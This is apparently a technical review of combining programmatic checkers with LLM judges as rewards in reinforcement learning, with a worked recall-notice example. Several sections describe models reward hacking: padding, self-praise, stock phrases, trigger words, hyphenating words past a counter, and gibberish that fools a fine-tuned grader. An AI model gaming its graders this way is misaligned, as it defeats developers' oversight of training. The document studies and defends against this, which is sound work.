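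Reasoning nearly eliminates this error. Three models with reasoning on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1 Sol read the actual responses without a rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state what it had assumed. When given an explicit rule, it named a winner in none of the 400.

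A weighted average at least makes its trade-offs explicit, even if a model chose the weights. The trade-offs are unstated when a judge gives a single mark for several requirements, as with Weng and colleagues' overall mark. Pan and colleagues recommend either declaring the trade-off or withholding the verdict. Users of RLCF could withhold a verdict by leaving the pair of responses out of training, but GRPO needs a reward for every response, so its users have to declare weights.

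Declaring a range of weights can settle more comparisons than requiring a winner with no disadvantages, but the extra verdicts are less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested both rules on 30,425 comparisons that people had rated on four criteria. Allowing each weight to vary between 0.20 and 0.40 settled 756 more comparisons. These extra verdicts contradicted the rater's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the stricter rule.

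### Verdicts that contradict their own findings

A judge that lists a response's faults and then gives an overall score may not base the score on the list. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge identified a student's key error but still gave the solution too many points. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on two computer-science exams. When an instructor's edit introduced incompatible instructions, the model's written comments still followed the rubric, but its scores no longer did. This would be a serious problem in training, where usually only the score enters the reward.

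CXBENCH uses a program to reconcile the two. The judge returns an overall verdict and a list of findings, each with a pass or fail, a severity and supporting evidence. The program then applies three rules:

- If any finding fails, the verdict becomes a fail.
- If the list has at least one finding and all of them pass, the verdict becomes a pass.
- If the list is empty, the judge's original verdict stands.

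The program records every override, so a developer can see how often the judge contradicts itself. The rules fail a run for a minor fault just as they do for a critical one. The second rule can also discard a valid objection that the judge counted in its verdict but left off the list.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues note that the procedure makes the verdict consistent but doesn't show that the findings are right. An expert also graded 120 of the runs used to develop the judge. The published rates imply that the judge passed 10 of the 93 runs that the expert failed, and failed 4 of the 27 that the expert passed.

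*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) avoids the problem by using a program, instead of a model, to derive the overall verdict from separate checks. The verdict is "refuted" if any check refutes a claim, and "verified" only if every check holds. Unlike CXBENCH, this method accounts for severity. Breaking a requirement that uses the word "should" counts as missing evidence, so on its own it leads to a "partial" verdict instead of "refuted".

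A weighted average of item scores has the same advantage, because a program computes the total. The judge's output can still be inconsistent if the reason given for an item doesn't match its score, or if the item scores don't match a separate overall mark.

### Logging disagreements and sampling them

To repair contradictions, a developer first needs a log of each grader's result before any averaging, and the judge's stated reason. Sorting the log by rubric item helps separate the causes. If one item accounts for many conflicts, its code or wording is probably wrong. If the conflicts are spread thinly across items and often disappear when the judge scores the same response again, they are probably noise.

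The log can also show which items are hard to satisfy together. Suppose 8 of 16 notices meet the word limit and 8 give a full explanation, but none do both. If the two items were unrelated, about four notices would do both.

Disagreement between graders can also grow during training. In *PROBE* (2026), the number of violations flagged by a judge rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a deterministic test of the same requirement confirmed none of them. This suggests that the model was learning to exploit the judge.

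The log records that two graders disagree but not which one is right, so a person has to decide at least a sample of the cases. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, does this for 181 of its 203 tasks. A deterministic grader scores the work, a language model independently checks the grade, and the researchers settle any disagreement before assigning the final score.

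*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, has a good procedure for keeping such decisions fair. Two models labelled 800 claims and agreed on 480. For each of the other 320, a person saw the claim, the source material and both labels in random order, without knowing which model had given which. The person could also reject both labels. That option is useful for rubric items too, since a program and a judge can both be wrong.

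Reviewing only disagreements misses cases where both graders make the same mistake. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, instead sampled 290 of a judge's decisions, including both passes and fails across different types of criteria. Annotators graded them again without seeing the judge's answers. Among the decisions that received a final human label, they confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. The judge's fails were about three times as likely to be wrong as its passes, which is a reason to include plenty of fails in the sample.

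Who reviews the sample also matters. Pan and colleagues used a data set in which four people compared the same responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. They applied a fixed rule to the criterion scores, under which a response could win only if it had no disadvantage on any criterion. The result contradicted a person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons when the rule used that person's own scores, and in 780 when it used the average scores of the other three people. For the recall notice, the retailer's own staff should therefore decide what counts as clear, even if other annotators are cheaper.

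### Choosing a repair

Once a person has ruled on enough cases to identify the cause, the developer can choose a repair.

| Cause | Typical sign in the log | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders score one requirement | The judge mentions it when scoring other items | Remove the duplicate |
| Literal and intended readings differ | The graders split the same way on many responses | Reword the item and adjust the code |
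| Degenerate text passes | Program items pass and most judged items get 0 | Let a coherence test prevail |
| Items pull against each other | Few or no responses pass both | State the trade-off or drop an item |
| Verdict contradicts findings | A high mark accompanies a listed failure | Compute the verdict from the findings |

Rewording items until the graders agree can't replace the human decision, because an item can become easier to grade consistently and still not measure what people wanted. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this kind of rewording with five judges and three data sets. A language model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with experts showed no detectable change.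 On medical conversations and on dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The study covered conflicts between judges, but the same risk applies to conflicts between a judge and a program.

### Repairing the word limit

Notice R has 131 words, so the program has already given it 0 for length. Suppose the judge also gives R half marks for clarity and comments that the notice is "longer than requested". The judge might also lower the tone score for the same reason. The table shows the effect on the rewards and on R's advantage, with the advantage divided by the standard deviation as usual.

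| How the judge treats R's length | P | Q | R | R's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +1.22 |
| Half marks for clarity | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.71 |
| Half marks for clarity and tone | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.71 |

In the last row, R loses three points for eleven extra words, as many as Q loses for the wrong refund. The rubric still gives the word limit a weight of 1, but its effective weight is 3, and training now discourages the notice that should have ranked first.

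The developer first checks the word count by hand, since a faulty counter would need a different repair. The developer then removes the word limit from the prompt the judge sees and scores R again several times. If the clarity score returns to full marks, the judge was penalising R for breaking the word limit. If it stays at half marks, the notice may be hard to follow.

Suppose the log contains 60 overlong notices with half marks for clarity. The retailer's staff read 20 of them without seeing the scores, and find 16 clear and 4 rambling. Probably between about 60% and 92% of all 60 notices are clear, so most of the clarity penalties just repeat the penalty for length. The four rambling notices show that length can also make a text less clear, so the judge should still be able to penalise that after the repair.

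The simplest repair is to remove the duplicate by deleting the word limit from the judge's prompt. The developer also tells the judge that a program checks the word count, but that padding still matters if it obscures the reason for the recall. R's reward returns to 0.90. If the judge still marks R down, the developer can reword the clarity item as "names the faulty part and explains the danger". This gives the judge less room to score length, but it may pass a notice that leaves the explanation until the last line.

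If the judge must also give an overall mark, it needs the whole prompt, so hiding the limit may not be practical. The developer can instead tell the judge that the notice has 131 words, that the limit is 120, and that the penalty has already been applied. The judge then doesn't have to guess the length, but knowing about one failure may make it score everything else more harshly. The developer can check for this effect by having the judge score a sample of notices with and without the information.

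The last option is to state which grader's result to use for each item. The word count item should use only the program's result, and the readability item should use the judge's score, whatever the count. If the card has no room for 131 words, the retailer can make the word limit a gate, which takes precedence over every other item.

Two edited notices can test the repair. Cutting R to 118 words without changing its explanation should raise the length score from 0 to 1 and leave the clarity score unchanged. Replacing the explanation in a 110-word notice with vague filler of the same length should lower the clarity score and leave the length score at 1. If either edit changes both scores, the graders are still measuring the same thing.

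## Checking that training does not exploit a grader

Repairs like these fix conflicts on responses the model has already written. Training keeps producing new responses, and some may contain tricks absent from the test samples.

### How a rare mistake spreads

In an evaluation, a judge that wrongly gives full marks to one notice in a hundred changes the average by at most 0.01, but in training the effect can grow. Suppose 1% of a model's recall notices contain a sentence that wins undeserved marks, and each update raises the odds of such a notice by 10%. These notices will make up 6% of the model's output after 20 updates, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100.

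Moving from half marks to full marks for tone adds 0.1 to P's reward, whether the notice has become kinder or has only gained a phrase the judge likes. Adding the phrase takes less skill, so the model is likely to learn to do that sooner. Gains in a hybrid reward therefore tend to come from whichever grader is easier to exploit, and a reliable word counter doesn't stop the model from exploiting the tone judge.

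Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this with two quantities. If p is the share of responses that a grader accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then

correct responses = p(1 − q)

If the share of responses the grader accepts, p, rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the share of accepted responses that are wrong, q, rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the average reward increases by a third, but correct accepted responses fall from 54% to 48% of the total. Rewarding errors trains the model to make more of them, and this effect gets stronger as accepted errors become more common. Errors can also increase while the model improves in other ways. For example, a model that learns to explain the recall more fully may also learn to pad the notice.

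Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't guarantee detection of grader exploitation, even if it contains every prompt, response and reward. The record would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct, so a monitor needs outside information about which responses are correct. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects a correct response.

A grader's mistakes do more harm when the model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and added known faults to an exact checker. Random errors and wrongly rejecting some answer formats mostly delayed learning, but rewarding any response that contained a chosen word did lasting damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" triggered the reward and 0.6% when "python"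 did.

The two words had different effects because the models learned a different habit with each. After "Certainly", they still did the arithmetic, but they stopped improving because wrong answers also earned full reward. After "python", they wrote something that looked like code and then made up a result. A grader fault like this can ruin a run even if almost no response triggers it at the start, so a low error rate before training is only weak evidence that the run will be safe.

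### Satisfying a program and persuading a judge

A model exploits a grading program by passing its test without serving the test's purpose. The sample word counter in the prompt-level specification framework counts a hyphenated string as one word, so a model could get a 131-word notice under the limit by adding hyphens instead of cutting text. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

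Such loopholes are already in the checker's code, so developers can look for them in advance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker, or running it on many odd inputs, before training starts. For coding tasks, one danger is a checker that runs only the visible tests or accepts whatever the program prints.

Judges give credit to text that only sounds as if it deserves it. For example, a model writing a notice might state that the notice explains everything clearly, or apologise four times. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into a stock phrase announcing a thought process.

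In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly models find such weaknesses. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature. They tested four features on two sets of prompts, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

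| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that tended to accompany good responses spread earliest, probably because training reinforced them along with response quality. A model trained to write recall notices would therefore be more likely to exploit apologies early than self-praise. Late exploits such as self-praise were still harmful. The model trained on HealthBench prompts with a self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

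### Rules and models as graders in training

Huang and colleagues compared graders by using them to train the same 7B model on mathematics. Rules worked better when a small reasoning model rechecked the answers they rejected, so the team fine-tuned a grader of the same size to do this rechecking better. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

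The fine-tuned grader did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of responses did not improve, and accuracy then collapsed. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol or gibberish. Even the best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, barely above the result with rules alone and below the result with the grader before fine-tuning. The reward from rules alone stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

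Huang and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of trick on many graders. The grader without fine-tuning also accepted many of them, although the model being trained never exploited it, perhaps because that model was too weak to find the tricks. A stronger model might therefore exploit a grader even if a weaker one did not. Graders that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much less vulnerable to the tricks. The average reward from one of these graders stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run.

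*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact reward with seven degraded versions, each with a fault at one stage of grading. One of the seven uses a model judge as the grader. Rewards that checked only the outcome reached their maximum within a few steps, leaving the model little more to learn from.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

The most detailed study of exploited rubric judges is by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each subject had one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses, but their grades did not affect the reward.

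Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

wrong share = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
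| Items wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong share of new credits | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only a tenth of all items. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the items it newly credited didn't deserve credit. The undeserved share also rose by about 25 points with 14B and 32B models, so the problem wasn't specific to a small model.

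Part of the increase may not be exploitation. When a model stops improving, it earns few new credits legitimately, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of all new credits. However, HealthBench, an outside test, shows a real decline with the weak judge. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end.

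The measured share of wrong credits from the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may be too high. The judge did about as well as the panel's members on labels from medical and science experts, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting.

They sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of an item with several parts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the response implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. These proportions barely changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. This is another reason to limit each item to a single, explicit point, whichever judge scores it.

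### When the rubric is at fault

A judge that applies every item correctly can still reward a worse response, because the rubric may leave something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. When the three reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

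The judges rated the responses from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Responses nearly tripled in length. The instructions for these comparisons told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with more neutral instructions might have favoured the starting model less often.

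The rubrics help explain the result. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, held 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for errors or forbidden content held only 8.6%. During training, satisfaction rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first type and fell slightly on the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on the second type, and with them the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 for the rubrics above. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody retrained the model with the weights changed.

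The imbalance matters most for items that no program covers. If a judge mainly checks whether something is present, adding text is the easiest way to earn marks, and the harm falls on qualities that no item measures. The recall rubric has this weakness despite its word limit. If P's writer goes eleven words over the limit and gets full marks for tone and clarity, the notice gains 0.2 and loses only 0.1. If the extra words falsely promise a replacement within two days, no item deducts marks for the false promise.

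*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the paper that introduced RLCF, described a similar problem a year earlier. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can touch on everything a checklist mentions without doing what the user asked. For this reason, every RLCF checklist includes the general item, which checks whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its style suits the context.

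Even at its maximum weight of 100, the general item is only one part of an average. Suppose a checklist has five other items, also weighted 100. An overview that averages 90 on those five and gets 10 on the general item scores 76.7, while a direct answer that averages 72 on the five and gets 95 on the general item scores only 75.8. The general item would have to be a gate to rule out overviews.

A program can supply part of the missing penalty using almost no compute. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4B model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 43% of its responses were at least 4,000 characters long. With a length penalty in the reward, only 0.2% were that long, and the model's score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. A length penalty won't lower the reward for a false statement in a short response, so the rubric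 still needs items about errors.

### Using disagreement between two judges

*Judging the Judges* mainly examines whether two judges make a better reward than one. Each judge reads the whole rubric and gives an overall rating from 1 to 5. When the reward was a plain average of the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 it reached with each judge alone.

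The method Liu, Harrington and colleagues propose adds two steps. It first weights each judge by its confidence. Instead of using only the rating a judge outputs, it reads the probability that the judge gives to each of the five ratings, computes their mean and variance, and sets

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

It then leaves out responses on which the judges disagree strongly. If the ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points, it replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, so the response has no effect on the update. For example, a notice is left out if its ratings are 3 and 5, but not if they are 4 and 5.

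| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Best single judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements left out | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both steps | 0.364 |

The gain may be less reliable than it appears in the table. In a test of the threshold on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.301 at 25%, 0.330 at 30% and 0.273 at 35%, although the 30% and 35% thresholds excluded only 5% and 2% of the responses. These differences seem partly due to chance, because they are large for such small changes in what was excluded. On science questions, where the researchers repeated each run five times, the lead over the best single judge was 0.412 to 0.406, which was not statistically significant.

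Leaving out disputed responses keeps the model from earning reward with tricks that fool only one judge. But the model isn't penalized for those tricks either, because the correct verdict of the judge that found the fault is also discarded. Tricks that fool both judges still earn reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

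Applying the same rule to a program and a judge makes sense only when both grade the same requirement. Otherwise, their scores can differ even when both are correct.

### Changing the rubric at every step

*Rubric Dropout* makes exploitation harder by removing a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each training step. All the responses in a group are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, but a trick aimed at one item no longer raises the score at every step.

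The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. In a medical run with the full rubric, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science prompts, the score from Claude had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

With half the items removed, Claude's average score over the last 200 steps was 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science. The peak score hardly changed on medicine and rose by about 2 points on science, so dropout mostly slows the decline. On science, the late average with dropout was 57.4, well below the ordinary run's peak of 67.5, so stopping the ordinary run at the right moment would have helped more than dropout.

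### A monitoring routine

Finding that moment takes measurements that the training reward can't provide. For the recall notices, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, test the programs on odd inputs and the judge on misleading responses, as in RLR3's audit. Set aside 300 prompts that training won't use.
2. Plot the program score and the judge score separately, along with the average length.
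3. Every 20 to 25 steps, have a reference judge from another model family grade the responses to the 300 prompts. Its scores must not enter the reward, or the model will learn to satisfy it too.
4. At the same checkpoints, have people read about 20 of the highest-scoring notices and compare them with early ones. They should recount the words in a few notices by hand.
5. Less often, have the reference judge compare new responses with the starting model's without seeing the rubric. A judge that uses the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

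The checkpoints below are invented to show what divergence looks like. The reward gives the programs 60% of the weight and the training judge 40%.

| Step (invented data) | Programs | Training judge | Reward | Reference judge | Notices that readers accept, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 13 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 15 |
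| 300 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 14 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 10 |

The reward rises at every checkpoint, but the reference judge's score peaks at step 200. The warning sign is that the two judges' scores then move in opposite directions. The size of the gap between them is weak evidence, because one judge may be stricter. Mixing the reference judge's score with the program score would delay the warning. That mixture still rises from 0.80 to 0.81 between steps 200 and 300, because the improvement in the program items outweighs the decline in writing.

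A stopping rule should allow for noise. If scores for single notices have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 300 notices each has a standard error of about 0.025. The drop of 0.02 at step 300 could be chance, but the drop of 0.09 at step 400 almost certainly isn't. A reasonable rule is to stop when the reference judge's score is more than 0.05 below its best while the training judge's score is still rising. The developer should also stop if readers find the same trick in many high-scoring notices, or if the comparison without a rubric starts to favour the starting model.

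Once readers have identified a trick, a program or a judge can count the responses that use it. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to when the gap between rewards was widening and a large share of high-scoring responses used the trick. They also built an agent that looks for tricks by comparing early and late responses in the training log. It detected exploitation in all six runs, on average within 20 steps of that start. This result is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof because the agent uses prior knowledge of what suspicious responses look like.

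Reference judges are fallible too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with a reasoning judge learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to check it. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely the same model is to write them without it. This gap normally shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In their four runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

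After stopping, the developer should return to the best checkpoint, step 200 in the invented run, and repair the grader before continuing. Continuing from step 400, even with a repaired grader, is riskier because the model can keep a behavior after it is no longer rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues switched to an exact checker on every second step, training no longer collapsed, but the model kept producing the trigger.

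## Testing whether two graders beat one

A second grader may add nothing to a training run even when the model exploits neither grader. Weng and colleagues trained four models with their full hybrid reward, and average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The reward clearly works, but training with the judge alone might have raised scores as much. Measuring what the second grader adds requires training a model without it for comparison.

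### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes only the reward between runs and keeps the starting model, prompts, judge, number of responses per prompt and number of updates the same.

The result still depends on what happens to the items that the removed grader scored. If a developer drops the programs from the recall rubric and has the judge score the word limit, the date and the refund instead, the test shows which grader should score those items. If the developer leaves those items unscored, the test shows whether rewarding them helps at all, which is a much easier test for the hybrid to pass.

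Training reward can't show whether two graders beat one, because each version of the reward has its own scale. In VerIF's runs, the reward rose little with code alone and much more with a judge alone. Peng and colleagues suspect that the coded constraints were hard to follow and that the judge was easier to satisfy or exploit.

The choice of checkpoint can also determine the result. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only a reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. The reward kept rising for most of that time. Their results table lists 79.6% for this kind of training, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse.

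### Adding code to two judge scores

Weng and colleagues varied only the reward across a set of runs with a 7B model. IFEval and the newer IFBench test constraints that a program can check, while GPT-4.1 grades WritingBench.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
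| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Adding code-based grading raised the average by 2.1 points, more than three times the gain from adding the overall mark to the rubric. Scores rose by 3.5 points on IFEval, 2.0 on IFBench and 0.9 on WritingBench. IFEval and IFBench, the two benchmarks that programs can grade, accounted for about 86% of the total gain. The extra attention to constraints didn't make the writing worse.

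This ablation doesn't show which grader should score explicit constraints, because the judge could score them whether or not code was also used. The rubric writer is instructed to include items on key constraints, though not too many, and the overall mark can reflect constraints too. Adding code therefore introduced a more exact grader and gave these constraints more weight, and either change could explain the gain.

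A comparison with another model also suggests that grading with code helps models follow constraints. Other researchers trained Rubicon-Preview with rubric rewards but no code grading, starting from the same 30B model as one of the four that Weng and colleagues trained. Rubicon-Preview gained 8.6 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of realistic user requests, but lost 2.7 on IFEval and 2.2 on IFBench. The model trained with the hybrid reward gained on all three. The two projects also used different data and training settings, so the lack of code grading is only one possible reason for the difference.

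Weng and colleagues also used the rewards to rank existing responses on RewardBench v2, without training anything. When both judge scores were already in use, adding code raised the overall result, an average of six categories, from 84.7 to 85.1. Nearly all of the gain came from precise instruction following, and the next table gives the scores in that category.

| Judge scores used | Stronger judge | Stronger judge and code | Weaker judge | Weaker judge and code |
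|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 61.8 | 66.4 | 34.4 | 46.6 |
| Rubric | 54.4 | 59.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Both | 68.3 | 71.0 | 44.2 | 53.8 |

Adding code gained 2.7 to 5.2 points with the stronger judge and 9.6 to 12.2 with the weaker one. The stronger judge without code still beat the weaker judge with code in every row.

Factuality fell slightly in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Perhaps a few factual prompts contain a checkable constraint, and a response that meets it outranks a more accurate one that doesn't. The comparisons share checkers and responses, so the repeated drop is weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

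### Code, judge or both in VerIF

Peng and colleagues tested both ways of removing the programs. They started from a version of Tülu 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Multi-IF tests instruction following in conversations with several turns and in several languages, and CFBench covers many types of constraints.

| Training reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
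| None | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code on hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge on soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Judge on all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code on hard, judge on soft (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| VerIF with a weaker judge | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

The comparison between VerIF and a judge that checks everything comes closest to the choice a developer faces with the recall notice. Checking the hard constraints with code instead of the judge added 2.8, 2.8 and 2.0 points.

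Part of that lead may come from the number of values the reward can take. VerIF averages two yes-or-no verdicts, so a response can earn 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge that gives one verdict on all of a prompt's constraints (about six) can award only 0 or 1, so more response groups tie. If the judge gave separate verdicts on the hard and soft constraints, both rewards would have the same three levels, and any remaining lead would be due to the code.

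The model trained with code alone scored 7 points lower on IFEval than the one trained with the all-purpose judge, even though programs can check every constraint in that benchmark. On CFBench, it did worse than before training. Most constraints in the training data are soft, and a code-only reward doesn't score them, so the model can fail to do most of what a prompt asks without losing any reward.

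When the judge scored only the soft constraints, IFEval still rose by 7.8 points, so some of the skill carries over to constraints that were not rewarded. This version also had the highest CFBench score, one point above VerIF. The paper's statement that removing any component hurts performance is therefore too strong, though a one-point difference is weak evidence when the benchmark is reported in whole numbers.

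The judge's quality mattered more than the programs on two of the three benchmarks. Replacing the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered VerIF's score by 7.6 points on IFEval and 5.5 on Multi-IF. A team with a poor judge may therefore gain more by improving it than by writing programs.

A better judge can be a small model. Peng and colleagues trained a 7B model on about 130,000 of QwQ's assessments and used it as the judge in VerIF. The model trained with this judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, 52.7 on Multi-IF and 70 on CFBench. The judge ran on one GPU, while QwQ used eight.

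### Programs and judge in RLCF

RLCF's ablation measures how often a response meets every constraint in a FollowBench instruction. The starting model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Content" constraints restrict what a valid answer may cover, for instance by requiring an answer about interest rates to consider inflation.

| Training reward | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
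| None | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

The mixture has the best average. Unexpectedly, adding RLCF's programs to the judge raised the content score by 11.2 points and lowered the format score by 4.7, even though the programs check syntax and format. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* suggests that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction. That doesn't explain why adding the programs raised the content score, because the judge-only version also uses checklists and has the lowest content score in the table.

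These differences may well be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with about 125 content cases and 150 format cases, so the changes amount to roughly 14 content responses and 7 format responses. If all the cases were independent, the mixture's 1.5-point lead over the judge alone would have a standard error of about 2.6 points.

In the ablation, the versions with and without code differ in their training pairs as well as their rewards, because RLCF keeps only the response pairs whose scores differ most on a single item. Suppose the judge gives two responses 70 and 60 on a keyword item, and the program passes only the second. Averaging in the program's scores of 0 and 100 gives 35 and 80, so the difference grows from 10 to 45 and the pair is more likely to enter the training set.

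### When adding code made things worse

In the same paper, the result reversed when training started from Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, and leaving the programs out mostly gave better results. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both compare a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge only | Judge and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 38.8 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
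| FollowBench, hardest level | 19.5 | 36.3 | 28.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.6 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 24.1 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 9.4 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

When the reward included the programs, training did not improve the model's Arena-Hard score. The paper does not report an IFEval score for judge-only training from this starting point, though IFEval is where the programs were most likely to help.

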